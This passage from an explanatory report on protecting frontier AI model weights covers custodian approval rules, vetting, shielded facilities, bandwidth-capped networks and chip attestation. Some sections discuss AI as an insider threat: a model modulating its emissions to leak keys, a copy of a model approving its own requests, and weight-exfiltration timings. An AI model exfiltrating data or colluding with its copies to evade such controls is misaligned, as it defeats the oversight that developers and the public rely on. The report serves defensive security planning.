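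A three-out-of-five scheme has ten possible trios of custodians. The chance that all three members of a given trio are corrupt and the other two custodians are honest is 0.02³ × 0.98², or about 0.0000077. Multiplying that by ten and adding the small chance that four or five custodians are corrupt gives about 0.00008 as the chance that at least three are corrupt. The chances that exactly five, four or three custodians can be reached are 0.590, 0.328 and 0.073, so the chance that at least three are available is 0.991.

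| Rule | Enough corrupt custodians to misuse it | Enough available to act |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0.02 | 0.9 |
| Two of two | 0.0004 | 0.81 |
| Two of three | 0.0012 | 0.972 |
| Three of five | 0.00008 | 0.991 |

Requiring approval from three of five people is better than requiring it from two of two, because an attacker must corrupt three people instead of two and the action can still go ahead if two are unavailable. However, it means vetting, paying and monitoring three more people. Rules that require everyone's participation have also proved fragile in practice. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, whose members design such schemes, had to rerun an election because one of its three trustees had lost a key and all three were needed to decrypt the result. It then changed the requirement to two of three trustees.

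ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system, has long divided control among more people for the key used to authenticate the top level of internet addresses. Seven outside volunteers hold credentials at each of its two American sites, and at least three must take part before the hardware will sign anything. They follow a script on camera, and ICANN publishes the recordings. This has worked well, though a jammed safe lock delayed one signing ceremony by several days in 2020.

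### When the custodians are not independent

The figure of 0.00008 depends almost entirely on the assumption that the custodians act independently. If all five report to one manager whom they would obey, and that manager is corrupt with probability 0.02, the chance of misuse rises to about 0.0201. That is about 260 times the figure in the table and slightly worse than trusting one person. Even a manager with a one in a thousand chance of being corrupt would raise the table's figure about fourteenfold.

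A shared employer has the same effect when the company itself is under suspicion. Giving five employees a key each does little to reassure a rival government if the chief executive can instruct all of them. The remedy is to give some of the keys to other organisations.

Requiring several custodians to approve an action can fail even when all of them are honest, if they rely on the same compromised equipment. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, whose wallet needed several people's signatures. The thieves had tampered with the web page the signers used to review transactions, so the signers saw a routine transfer when they were signing away control of the wallet. The FBI blamed North Korea, which is roughly the class of attacker that SL5 addresses.

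No single manager, employer, device or software supplier should have influence over as many custodians as the threshold requires. If three of five custodians must approve an action, at most two should come from any one reporting line, and the group should use at least three kinds of device to read and sign requests, each with its own software. The custodians should also avoid all being out of reach at once, as they would be if all five took the same flight.

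The calculation also assumes that people are corrupted at random, but a state intelligence service chooses its targets. It can study all five people, learn which one gambles and which one has relatives abroad, and spend years on the three most vulnerable. The table is best used to compare rules, not to predict how often theft will happen.

### Vetting and watching the custodians

Vetting is meant to lower the 0.02 figure, which has a larger effect when the threshold is high. If the custodians are independent, halving the figure to 0.01 makes misuse four times less likely under a two-of-two rule and about eight times less likely under a three-of-five rule.

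Thiergart and colleagues assign every job to one of five Sensitivity Levels (SenL), according to its access to covered models and critical infrastructure. The company reviews these assignments each year, and each level adds to the obligations of the one before it.

| Level | Checks | Main obligations |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Disclosure form, periodic criminal-record checks, account audits | Confidentiality agreement, consent to monitoring |
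| SenL-3 | Disclosure form, closer monitoring | Report foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Adds interviews with the employee and referees | Accept dual authorization, give notice of travel |
| SenL-5, the weight custodians | The same interviews, with intensive monitoring of their work on restricted systems | Custodian procedures, restrictions after leaving |

The disclosure form imitates the SF-86, the long questionnaire for American security clearances. The company can check the answers only against sources that a private employer may lawfully use, so it can't ask an intelligence service whether an applicant has met a foreign agent. Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited" and list whether it is adequate for SL5 as an open question. They suggest that companies may need classified contracts, information from the government or new legal authority.

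The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, a working version of the same control, offers two options in response to this doubt. A company can enter a formal partnership in which the government investigates its staff and decides who passes, or it can use the SenL scheme by itself. The task force considers the partnership stronger but notes that it may need new law. The government's capacity for background investigations has improved. Its largest provider worked faster in early 2026 than at any time in over a decade, according to PAC's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). But a clearance does not guarantee that someone is trustworthy. Aldrich Ames of the CIA passed two polygraph tests while selling secrets to Moscow.

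Because people change after they are hired, the draft also calls for an insider threat programme that includes information security, personnel security, physical security, lawyers and human resources, and that can suspend someone's access when warning signs appear. According to NIST's commentary on this control, some insider crimes follow a period of visible resentment or conflict at work, which colleagues notice before software can detect it. Using personnel records to look for these signs raises privacy problems. Thiergart and colleagues don't know how much monitoring the laws of California and Illinois would allow, which matters because so many AI companies are in California. They also don't know how to screen foreign staff to an equivalent standard.

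Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, which it activated in May 2025, covers "basic" insiders but excludes "sophisticated" ones, defined as anyone who has access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. That includes the custodians who use the two-party system. The system may well hinder them, but Anthropic doesn't claim to be secure against them. It has since set itself a target of 1 January 2027 for keeping central records of all its critical AI development work and using AI to search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, both human and AI.

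Anthropic and OpenAI both had approval systems before 2026. In 2023, Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* called for systems in which nobody has permanent access to critical environments and everyone must ask a coworker for temporary access and give a reason. It noted that large technology companies already worked this way and argued that small AI labs could too. OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* describes an internal service, AccessManager, that sends requests to approvers chosen by policy, requires several approvals for storage that holds model weights, and lets permissions expire. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it was still reducing "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls, and OpenAI was still reducing permanent permissions when it tightened its research systems in August 2026.

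### Approval without scrutiny

An approver who never refuses a request only adds delay. If the second person approves nine out of ten requests without reading them, dual authorization can stop at most one bad request in ten.

Crews have neglected required checks even on nuclear weapons, where the stakes are plain to everyone. The US Air Force forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon and requires each successive crew to check what it is handling. In August 2007, airmen at Minot in North Dakota loaded six cruise missiles with live warheads onto a bomber instead of missiles with dummy warheads, and the crew flew them to Louisiana. Nobody noticed for about 36 hours. Several crews had skipped their checks or done them incompletely, and an officer on the bomber had inspected only one missile, on the side that carried only dummies. Each crew probably thought its own check was less necessary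 because others were checking too.

The most effective remedy is to reduce the number of requests. The SL5 draft allows AI-written experiments to run in confined environments outside the Weight Enclaves without full human review, so the custodians don't have to make thousands of small decisions. A company can also mix false requests in with the real ones and count how many its approvers catch. NIST suggests rotating the approvers' duties to make collusion harder, but an approver who is new to a project is less able to see that a request makes no sense.

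### Emergency overrides

Tenable's *AC-3(2)* preserves an older wording of the NIST control, under which organisations do not require dual authorization when an immediate response is necessary for public or environmental safety. Thiergart and colleagues quote a more cautious wording, under which organisations need only consider the risk of requiring it in such cases. Their draft adds no override procedure, so a company has to design its own.

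An override that lets one person do anything in an emergency gives attackers a reason to create emergencies. It is safer to let one person stop things but not release them. A lone engineer could then cut a network link, revoke a key or halt a training run at any hour, but could not export weights. OpenAI's alert procedure also favors stopping. If its monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, and the safety, security and research teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. A malicious employee could abuse the power to stop, but the company can usually undo a needless pause and can't undo a theft. Deleting weights is an exception and should need several approvals, even though it looks like a kind of shutdown.

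Good preparation removes most of the remaining cases. If a second site already holds an encrypted copy, a fire at the first does not require a hurried export. Sometimes the rule itself has to be relaxed, as in April 2020, when the pandemic kept ICANN's volunteers from travelling. Several sent the keys to their deposit boxes to ICANN's staff and watched the ceremony by video. For that day one organisation held nearly everything, and the protection depended on the cameras. ICANN announced the change in advance and had the hardware sign enough material to last nine months, to avoid repeating the exception soon.

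### Whether an AI agent may approve

AI already takes part in some reviews. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it used its model Claude to help review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files. OpenAI expects models to drive most of its security work soon. An AI approver would read every line of every request and answer at any hour, both of which people do badly.

Neither the NIST control nor the SL5 draft provides for an AI approver. The NIST commentary refers to "two authorized individuals", and a SenL-5 custodian must attend interviews and accept restrictions after leaving the job. The security risks are a stronger reason for caution than this wording. An AI model with authorised access is itself a possible insider, as Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* argues. Five copies of one model are also much closer to one custodian than to five, because they share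 the same flaws. A requester could write a justification that manipulates the model reading it. In the opening case, the request may also come from a copy of the model that would approve it.

If an AI system supplies one of two approvals and someone can fool it, the remaining human is the only safeguard, and the chance of misuse returns to 0.02. Using the AI system as an extra check avoids this. It can block a request or send it back with questions, but the number of human approvals required stays the same. If it wrongly blocks one request in twenty, the three-of-five rule still lets about 94% of legitimate requests through at the first attempt, and the custodians can review the rest again. This small delay is worth accepting for a check that doesn't become less careful with repetition, as long as the custodians keep reading the requests it doesn't flag.

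## Building and guarding the site

Approval rules govern what people do through the company's own systems. They don't stop someone from cutting through a wall and pulling disks out of a rack, or someone next door from picking up stray signals from the servers. The site has to prevent both, and to limit how much data can leave over the network if every other defence has failed.

Thiergart and colleagues start their building design from the American standards for a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a room or building where the government keeps intelligence secrets. A visitor would pass through a fence, a controlled building, a double door and a sealed hall before reaching a shielded rack.

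### From the fence to the Red Zone

The outer layers mainly give early warning. Under the Intelligence Community's *Physical and Technical Security Standards for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), a site gets credit for "security in depth" if at least one outer layer makes intruders more likely to be detected before they reach the SCIF. Under its companion manual, the *ICD ICS 705 Tech Spec*, the layer can be a fenced compound with a controlled gate, a building with its own locks and alarms, or alarmed offices around the SCIF. The SL5 draft mentions similar layers but leaves the choice to the company.

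A Red Zone is an area that may hold or process protected information, and every machine with a network path to that information has to be in one. A Black Zone has no such path. The two can share a building, so the company's public web servers could be in a Black Zone a few metres from a Red one. The cooling plant is harder to classify because its pumps don't expose model weights, but someone who stops them can shut down the hall. Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled how far separate Red Zones may share power, cooling and fire suppression.

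The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone form one closed shell. It muffles speech, has no windows unless a safety code requires one, and has no gaps around pipes, ducts or cables. The Intelligence Community also wants any break-in to leave visible damage, even above a false ceiling, so that a spy can't make a hole, plant a device and close the hole unnoticed.

People enter through a vestibule with the interlocking doors described earlier. The inner door opens only after the visitor has proved their identity in more than one way and sensors have detected no one else in the vestibule. Two authorised people must be inside the site at all times. A vestibule that admits one person at a time would leave the first arrival alone inside, so the site needs a way to admit people in pairs.

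The access rules cause a larger problem if a company follows them literally. Every desk with access to the SL5 network, even in a remote office, has to be in a Red Zone, and only staff with the highest clearance, which is meant for weight custodians, may enter a Red Zone without an escort. A company with 300 researchers would have to make them all custodians, which defeats the purpose of a small trusted group, or have custodians escort them all day. Offices and weight halls probably need separate zones with different entry rules, but the draft has only one kind of Red Zone.

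The draft also bans wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video-conferencing equipment from Red Zones. Staff leave their phones and watches outside, and technicians remove or disable the wireless parts of any computer that goes in. This is stricter than the rule for SCIFs, where a radio transmitter is allowed if an expert judges the risk low and the accrediting official approves. The draft is unclear about whether the ban covers security cameras. Exempting them would be reasonable, since a recording of who opened which rack is useful evidence, but the cameras would need wired connections and their own protection.

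An attacker may find it easiest to get in before the site opens. In the 1980s the United States found that Soviet workers had filled the structure of its new Moscow embassy with listening devices, and it eventually had American builders with security clearances replace the top floors. The *ICD ICS 705 Tech Spec* therefore calls for a construction security plan before anyone awards a contract, with measures such as identity checks and random searches of workers. It also warns that makers of prefabricated rooms may wrongly advertise them as ready for accreditation.

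American standards for these rooms have become stricter. In *Leasing SCIF Space*, Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore (2025) describe a 2025 revision as the largest in 15 years. It requires radio shielding built into the walls, ceilings and doors, and they expect that many existing SCIFs, if not most, will need a complete rebuild. The SL5 draft still cites the 2010 directive and a 2020 edition of the manual, although Thiergart and colleagues say that SL5 may need an updated version. A company about to build should follow the newer rules and expect to wait for vault doors and special seals, because defence contractors with old SCIFs need them too.

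### Whether the guards arrive in time

A wall only delays people with tools. Designers of nuclear sites have long used the test that the delay remaining after the first detection must exceed the time the guards need to respond. Delay before detection doesn't count, because an undetected intruder can take as long as necessary to get through.

Suppose an intruder needs one minute to get over the fence and cross the yard, three to break through the building door, two to cut through the Red Zone wall, and two to open the rack and take the disks. Guards arrive five minutes after the alarm.

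| First alarm | Delay still ahead | Margin with a 5-minute response |
|---|---|---|
| At the fence | 8 minutes | 3 minutes to spare |
| At the building door | 7 minutes | 2 minutes to spare |
| At the Red Zone wall | 4 minutes | 1 minute too late |
| Motion sensor inside | 2 minutes | 3 minutes too late |

The draft requires sensors on the entry points of the Red Zone and motion detection inside it. At this site, an alarm in either place comes too late, so a company could install every sensor the draft requires and still fail the test. It could pass by adding a sensor to the building door, or by building a Red Zone wall that takes five minutes to cut through instead of two. A stronger fence would help only if the alarm went off before the intruder started to breach it.

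Sensors also miss some intruders. If the fence and door sensors each miss one intruder in ten, independently, both will miss one in a hundred. Inner sensors, however good, don't lower that figure, but they may help the guards catch the intruder on the way out.

The 5-minute figure is uncertain. The draft requires a response within 5 minutes for open storage, where protected material lies outside approved safes, and within 15 minutes for closed storage, where staff lock it in safes when they leave. Servers that run day and night can't go into a safe, so a data hall counts as open storage and needs the 5-minute response. The federal rule for Top Secret material in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) allows 15 minutes for open storage with security in depth, meaning layered controls, and 5 minutes without it. A company with such controls could therefore cite the federal rule to justify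 a 15-minute response where the draft requires 5.

At the example site, a 15-minute response would be too slow wherever the alarm went off, because the barriers add up to only eight minutes of delay. SCIF walls don't add much. Even for open storage, the *ICD ICS 705 Tech Spec* suggests three layers of gypsum board on studs if the site has security in depth, and adds steel mesh or plywood if it doesn't. Gypsum board blocks sound and shows damage well, but a saw cuts through it quickly. An outer fence can therefore justify both a weaker wall and a slower guard response, and a site that uses both allowances may lose more time than the fence adds.

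Automating the response could make it faster. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that chips could erase sensitive data when they detect tampering. If an alarm in the Red Zone also made the servers erase their keys and cut their power within ten seconds, even the motion sensor would give enough warning, and the thief would be left with encrypted disks. The drawbacks are that a false alarm would stop a training run and that a saboteur could set off the alarm on purpose. It makes sense to reserve this response for a breach of the Red Zone itself and have guards respond to alarms at the fence.

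None of this stops an insider, who sets off no alarm. The two-person rule has to do that job.

### Signals that leak through the walls

Every changing current gives off a faint radio signal, and in a computer the currents change with the data. During the Second World War, an engineer at Bell Labs noticed that an instrument across the room jumped whenever an encryption machine handled a letter. To convince the army, Bell's engineers recorded the signals for an hour from a building about 25 metres from an army code room and recovered about three quarters of the secret text. The American government calls this problem and its remedies TEMPEST. Information can also leak along power cables, so the draft requires dedicated power conditioning as well as radio shielding.

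Thiergart and colleagues also warn of a danger specific to AI, that an advanced model might vary its own emissions to send messages. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University showed in 2014 that software could make a computer's display cable transmit data to a phone up to seven metres away, at up to 60 bytes per second. At that speed, sending a model of 8 trillion bits would take over 500 years, but sending a 256-bit encryption key would take about half a second. Shielding is therefore more important for preventing leaks of keys, short messages and research ideas than for preventing bulk theft of weights.

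The draft requires shielded racks for systems in Weight Enclaves that process covered models. The racks must attenuate signals from 1 kHz to 10 GHz by 100 decibels, which cuts their power by a factor of ten billion. In open air, power falls with the square of the distance, so the shielding cuts the range at which a signal can be picked up by a factor of 100,000. By this simple rule, a spy who could have listened from a kilometre away would have to come within a centimetre.

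Even with a ten-billion-fold reduction, a one-watt transmitter inside the rack could put a tenth of a billionth of a watt outside it, enough for an ordinary phone to pick up. Stray emissions from computers are usually far weaker than one watt, so the shield is enough for those. The wireless ban is meant to keep stronger sources out.

Distance also weakens the signal a listener receives, by 40 dB if they are moved from 10 metres to a kilometre away. A site surrounded by its own empty land therefore gets part of its protection from distance alone, unlike an office in San Francisco with strangers behind the wall.

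The draft's figure probably doesn't hold for every kind of field. It comes from the NSA's *National Security Agency Specification for Shielded Enclosures* (1994), which requires power-line filters to provide 100 dB of attenuation from 1 kHz to 10 GHz. For the enclosure itself, the specification refers to a chart and has testers measure magnetic fields, electric fields and radio waves separately. ETS-Lindgren's *Shielding Model Series 81 Radio Frequency Shielded Enclosure* (2026), the data sheet for one enclosure sold for this purpose, lists 100 dB against magnetic fields at 100 kHz but only 20 dB at 1 kHz. At 20 dB, a hundred million times more power gets through than at 100 dB. Slowly changing magnetic fields are hard to block and can't carry much data, so the lower figure may be acceptable. But a company that copies the draft's sentence into a purchase contract is asking for shielding that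 this product doesn't offer.

Small gaps ruin a shield, so testers following the NSA specification measure around the whole door frame, at air ducts, filters and joints, and at least once for every 180 square feet of surface. The lowest reading is the result for the whole enclosure. Ordinary SCIF construction falls far short of this standard, according to In Compliance Magazine's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*. Builders put foil between layers of wallboard, then drive screws through it, and they often leave the floor, the ceiling and the holes for pipes untreated. A room that meets the NSA specification needs shielding on all six sides, special doors, and filters or treated openings for every cable and pipe. The article also says that project documents often confuse the two standards and that most general contractors don't know enough about shielding to notice. The SL5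 draft uses both, one for the room and the other for the racks, so its builders could easily make the same mistake.

AI racks are hard to shield. A rack of Nvidia's GB200 chips draws about 120 kilowatts, and all that power has to enter through filters and leave as heat through pipes or ducts. Each rack also has at least one door that technicians open for repairs, and the shield does little while the door is open. Shielding the whole hall would require a few special doors instead of hundreds, but a receiver hidden in the hall would then be inside the shield. Thiergart and colleagues intend shielded racks to be a second layer inside a shielded room, which is the safest arrangement and presumably the most expensive.

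### The isolated network

The SL5 network has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. Thiergart and colleagues call it air-gapped, although it can join several sites over encrypted links. Each end of a link has two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. Traffic from a Weight Enclave that leaves a Red Zone must also run through hardened, alarmed conduit even when it is encrypted, whereas SCIF rules require this only for unencrypted traffic. Such conduit is practical between neighbouring buildings but hardly between cities, and the draft leaves open whether any long-distance link can withstand an attack by a state.

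Isolation is less effective at keeping attacks out. The Stuxnet worm reached the isolated machines that controlled Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably on a USB stick, and an AI company needs far more outside data than a centrifuge hall does. In the draft, all outside data stays in a physically separate staging area until software has screened it, and people review at least a sample of what the software flags. Thiergart and colleagues admit that current screening can't reliably catch content crafted by a sophisticated attacker. Designers therefore have to assume that some hostile content will get through and concentrate on restricting what can leave the site.

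Weight Enclaves are the innermost part of this network, and each stays within a single facility. Training, fine-tuning, running the model and studying its internal workings all happen there. Checkpoints, the snapshots a company saves during training so that it can restart after a failure, also belong there. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that each checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model.

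RAND's design for secure data centres uses data diodes, links that physically carry data in only one direction. Diodes work well for bringing data in, but users also need to get the model's answers out, so there must also be an outbound link. A bandwidth cap limits how much data can leave through it.

### How long it would take to copy the weights

The earlier example worked out the cap from a target of one year. Starting from the cap shows more clearly what a company gives up at each setting. A model with 1 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), stored at 8 bits each, takes up 8 trillion bits. With a cap of 1 million bits per second, copying it takes about 93 days. With a cap of 10,000 bits per second, it takes about 25 years.

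As in the earlier example, a thief can compress the model to a quarter of its size and take a different part from each of four enclaves. Here the compression cuts each parameter from 8 bits to 2, which loses some quality. The last column of the table shows how much ordinary text one enclave can output under the same cap.

| Cap per enclave | Full copy, one exit | Compressed to a quarter | Compressed, four exits | Text output per second |
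|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes | 8 minutes | 31 million tokens |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 23 days | 6 days | 31,250 tokens |
| 100 kbit/s | 2.5 years | 232 days | 58 days | 3,125 tokens |
| 10 kbit/s | 25 years | 6.3 years | 1.6 years | 312 tokens |

A cap of 1 Mbit/s looks reasonable in the second column but poor in the fourth, where theft takes six days, less time than many companies take to notice a break-in. At 10 kbit/s, even the best-placed thief needs more than a year and a half, by which time the model may be out of date. However, the enclave can then support only about three copies of the model, each writing 100 tokens per second.

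The table assumes that the thief gets the whole line. A careful thief would use only a tenth of it to avoid notice, and would take ten times as long. But the thief may have years, and in three years of unnoticed operation a 1 Mbit/s line could carry out the full model almost twelve times. The company should therefore compare the copying time with the whole period in which the model is worth stealing, rather than with the length of a typical break-in.

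The cap protects large files, but some thefts need much less data. Suppose a rival already has last year's model, and the company made this year's by adjusting it. If the rival can compress the adjustments to 1% of the model's size, sending them through a 1 Mbit/s cap will take 22 hours. The cap gives almost no protection to ideas, because a ten-page description of a new training method, at about 5,000 tokens, gets through even the 10 kbit/s cap in 16 seconds.

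Honest users can also compress text, often to a quarter of its size. At 10 kbit/s, that would raise the output from 312 tokens per second to about 1,250. The compression should happen at the boundary, after any inspection, because compressed data looks random and stolen weights would look much the same.

All these figures depend on the device that enforces the cap. If software in the enclave can change the cap, an attacker who controls the enclave can too. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want hardware to enforce it, and someone will have to show that the hardware does so.

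### What becomes difficult

A company can't serve the public from such a network because the draft forbids outside connections, and relaxing this rule probably wouldn't help. In October 2025 OpenAI said that developers were putting 6 billion tokens a minute through its programming interface, or 100 million a second. At 32 bits each, that is 3.2 billion bits per second, fast enough to copy out the 8-trillion-bit model in 42 minutes. Even if only a tenth of those tokens were output, it would take about seven hours. A cap on outgoing data high enough for a mass-market product would therefore be too high to protect the weights. The developer in the opening case avoids this problem because it uses its model only internally. A developer whose best model is also its main product has to protect the weights some other way, or keep the product outside the strictest category.

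Training across several sites is nearly as hard, because large transfers between enclaves have to travel on encrypted disks. A 1-terabyte disk that arrives by courier after 12 hours has moved a respectable 185 million bits per second on average, but chips that train a model together normally exchange results every few seconds, and a courier allows perhaps one exchange a day. DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2023 for training over slow connections, let groups of chips work alone for about 500 steps at a time. If a step takes ten seconds, daily exchanges would leave them working alone for 8,640 steps, about 17 times as many. Thiergart and colleagues mention daily exchanges by disk as a speculative option for reinforcement learning. This would also mean transporting a disk with sensitive training data every day, and the custodians would soon be approving exports out of habit.

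Repairs are a more ordinary but constant burden. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, most of them due to hardware. A hall with 100,000 chips and the same failure rate would have nearly 50 a day. Technicians can fix many of these with a restart or by switching to a spare. For the rest, two cleared people have to enter the hall and open a shielded rack. If the manufacturer sends a specialist, a custodian has to stay with them throughout. A broken part that might still hold weights shouldn't go back to the factory under warranty, so the company has to destroy it and buy another.

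The company can plan for this by installing more spare machines than usual and letting failed ones wait. A team could then enter twice a week and repair them all at once. With fewer people going in and out, an insider would also have fewer opportunities to do harm.

### Ordinary practice and the cost of the difference

Commercial data centres also have fences, guards, badges and cameras. They differ from SL5 sites mainly in accepting less inconvenience. The Security Industry Association's *Data Center Security Principles* (a trade body's guide for the people who protect such sites) recommends "proportionate security friction", meaning no more inconvenience than a risk requires. When two measures protect equally well at the same total cost, it favours the one that disrupts operations less. This is good advice for a site that serves paying customers and faces ordinary thieves, but the SL5 draft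 assumes an attacker with a billion dollars and so accepts heavy friction.

The two also disagree about suppliers. The Security Industry Association advises buying from fewer brands, because simpler systems are easier to maintain and have fewer weak points. Thiergart and colleagues require two brands of encryption device on every link between sites, so that compromising one manufacturer isn't enough to defeat the encryption. Mixing brands is worth the added complexity at the few points where a single hidden flaw would expose everything, but fewer brands are better for the hundreds of door locks and cameras.

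NIST's standards are unfinished and may fall between these two extremes. Topics at NIST's July 2026 workshop, *Securing AI Data Center*, included facility construction and physical security.

There is little evidence on cost, and it comes from ordinary SCIFs. Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction* puts the upper end of construction costs at $1,000 per square foot. At that price, a hall of 100,000 square feet would cost $100 million. If it held 100,000 chips at $30,000 each, the chips would cost $3 billion, thirty times as much. The hall could cost more relative to the chips, because the figure is not for AI sites and may not cover shielded racks or the cooling they need.

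Guards are cheaper still. Staffing one post around the clock takes about five employees, including cover for leave and training. A site might have twelve posts: six for the response team, four for the gates and alarm room, and two for custodians in the hall. That requires 60 people, who cost $9 million a year at $150,000 each.

Idle chips would probably cost more than the guards. If the $3 billion of chips lasts five years, each year of use costs $600 million. If slow repairs and cautious software checks left the chips idle for an extra 5% of the time, the company would waste $30 million a year, more than three times the cost of the guards. These figures are illustrative, but a company should probably spend freely on spare machines, extra custodians and anything else that shortens these delays.

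Radio shielding costs much more to add after construction, according to the Intelligence Community standard, and Stolley and colleagues note that refitting an existing SCIF for the new rules may cost more than rebuilding it. Government accreditation typically takes another 12 to 18 months. A private company that accredits its own site can skip that wait but loses the outside check.

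## Proving what hardware and software are running

When a company accredits its own site, outsiders have to trust its account of what is inside. Some processors can provide better evidence through remote attestation, in which the chip signs a report identifying itself and the software it has loaded. Thiergart and colleagues require this feature in AI accelerators, the chips that do most of the computation for training and running models. In the opening case, such reports could help a rival government check that the model now running is the one that passed safety tests. But a report from a counterfeit or altered chip is worthless, so the checks have to begin before the chip reaches the site.

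### From the factory to the rack

Someone who alters an accelerator during manufacturing can build in a backdoor that bypasses every later defence. Only the chip's maker can guard against this directly, so the SL5 draft calls for anti-tamper measures throughout design, manufacturing and assembly. The buyer has to keep an inventory of its suppliers, assess them continuously, and make them pass its security requirements down to their own subcontractors. The American government's Trusted Foundry programme could help with some components, but private companies can use it only if they are contracting for the government.

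Before accepting a batch, the company tests a sample. Thiergart and colleagues want these tests to confirm that the host (the ordinary computer that feeds the accelerator) can't read protected memory, that the accelerator produces valid attestation reports, and that it rejects unsigned firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls the accelerator). Inspectors also X-ray critical parts, analyse their materials and test them electrically, before first use and periodically afterwards.

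Suppose 10,000 accelerators arrive and the company tests 300 at random. If 100 are counterfeit, the sample has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If a spy has altered a single chip, the chance of testing it is 3%. Sampling is therefore good at detecting large-scale fraud but would probably miss the targeted tampering expected from the attacker that SL5 addresses. Even testing all 10,000 could miss a well-made backdoor, because it does nothing until its owner activates it. An inspector can't look for it directly either, because the chips have too many transistors. NVIDIA, which makes the most widely used accelerators, says its Rubin chip has 336 billion. The company can at least make targeting harder by drawing its chips at random from the maker's general stock, so that nobody earlier in the supply chain knows which ones it will get.

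Buyers don't yet have an agreed way to ask for better evidence. Participants in a January 2026 workshop called for evidence-based trust models and a common vocabulary for hardware security (Rekhi, Goren and Guo, *Workshop on Rolling Next-Generation Secure Hardware Into Standards*). NIST's summary of the recommendations (2026) includes verifiable components and procurement requirements that reward them.

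### The identity key and the measured start-up

During manufacturing, the maker burns a secret key into the accelerator's circuits and issues a certificate for the matching public key, so nobody can fake the chip's identity by copying its label or serial number. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell accelerators have such a key. The AI company's technicians should record each accelerator's identity and rack when they install it.

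Two checks take place when the accelerator starts. In secure boot, the chip runs firmware only if it has the maker's signature. This blocks firmware written by an attacker, but an old version with a known flaw may still have a valid signature. Measured boot records which version the chip loaded. In a common design, permanent code in the chip hashes the firmware before running it, and each program then does the same for the next. The chip keeps a running total by hashing each new hash together with the previous total. Software can add to this total but can't reset it, so a malicious program that loads late in the sequence can't erase the evidence that it loaded.

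### Attestation, message by message

Suppose the covered weights are stored encrypted on the accelerator's storage, and a key server inside the site holds the decryption key. The sequence below is simplified.

1. The key server picks a random number of 256 bits, called the challenge, and sends it to the host with a request for a report.
2. The host passes the challenge to the accelerator. A dishonest host can delay or drop it but can't answer it, because the host has no access to the accelerator's signing key.
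3. The accelerator creates a temporary pair of keys. It puts the challenge, its start-up measurements and the temporary public key into a report, and signs the report with its attestation key.
4. The host returns the report with a chain of certificates. The maker vouches for the accelerator's identity key, which in turn vouches for the attestation key.
5. The key server checks the certificates, looks for the device on a list of withdrawn ones, and checks the signature and the challenge. It then compares the measurements with a list of approved software.
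6. If everything matches, the key server encrypts the weights key with the temporary public key and sends it. Only the accelerator that signed the report can unlock it.

The challenge prevents replay, in which an operator records an honest report and sends it again after changing the software. In the earlier toy scheme, the signature on 4 was 16. Suppose the approved software has the measurement 3, Monday's challenge is 1, and the accelerator signs their sum, 4. On Tuesday the operator loads different software and sends Monday's signature, 16. But Tuesday's challenge is 2, so the key server requires a signature on 5. Checking 16 gives 4, so the server doesn't release the key. If there were only a few possible challenges, the operator could wait for an old one to repeat. A challenge of 256 random bits will never repeat in practice.

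Even if each challenge is fresh, an operator with one compliant machine and one noncompliant machine can forward the noncompliant machine's challenge to the compliant one and return its answer. This relay doesn't compromise the key server, because only the compliant machine can unlock the key the server sends. But it can mislead an inspector who wants to know what a particular rack is running, since the report is genuine but comes from a machine elsewhere. To guard against this, the inspector can compare the reports with the record of which machine identity belongs to which rack, and open a few racks to check that the record is correct.

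The list of approved software needs as much protection as the key, because an administrator who can add an entry alone can approve a program that copies the weights. Changes to the list should therefore need the same approvals as a release of keys. The custodians then no longer have to approve every restart, since the key server can handle restarts by itself.

### Attesting again after a change

An accelerator has to attest again after a software update, a repair or a restart. NVIDIA's chips lose the keys that protect a session when they reset, which makes this easy to enforce, because the accelerator doesn't get the weights key back without a new attestation report. The SL5 draft goes further and requires continuous verification.

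Legitimate changes can also make attestation fail. Some NVIDIA accelerators can permanently switch off a faulty memory channel and keep working. This alters the measurements, and older driver software treated the result as a mismatch. NVIDIA told customers that such failures were not a security vulnerability, but a technician who has seen many harmless failures will be tempted to approve the next one without investigating. The accelerator should not receive keys until two people have found the cause. Staff should also update the reference measurements before they install new software. NVIDIA's release notes set minimum versions for the accelerator's firmware, parts of the host's software and the program that checks the reports, so all of these have to be updated together.

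### What a valid report establishes

A valid report is strong evidence of the device's identity and of the software it measured, but an outsider usually wants to know more.

| Claim | What a valid report shows | What else the outsider needs |
|---|---|---|
| The accelerator is genuine | It holds a key that the maker certified | Confidence that nobody has extracted the key |
| It runs the approved software | It loaded that software when it started | Defences against attacks on running software |
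| The software is safe | Nothing | People who have read and tested the code |
| The weights are the ones that passed the tests | Nothing, unless the approved software hashes them as it loads them | Approved software that does this, and the hash from the day of the tests |
| It is in the declared building | Nothing | An inspection on site |
| The company has no other accelerators | Nothing | Sales records, electricity use, searches |

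A measurement is a hash, so it identifies a program without revealing what the program does. Reviewers can read the source code, build the program themselves, and check that its hash matches the measurement. This requires a build process that always produces exactly the same file, which developers have to plan for. Reviewers may still miss a flaw that lets an attacker take over the approved program while it runs, and the measurements taken at start-up won't change if that happens.

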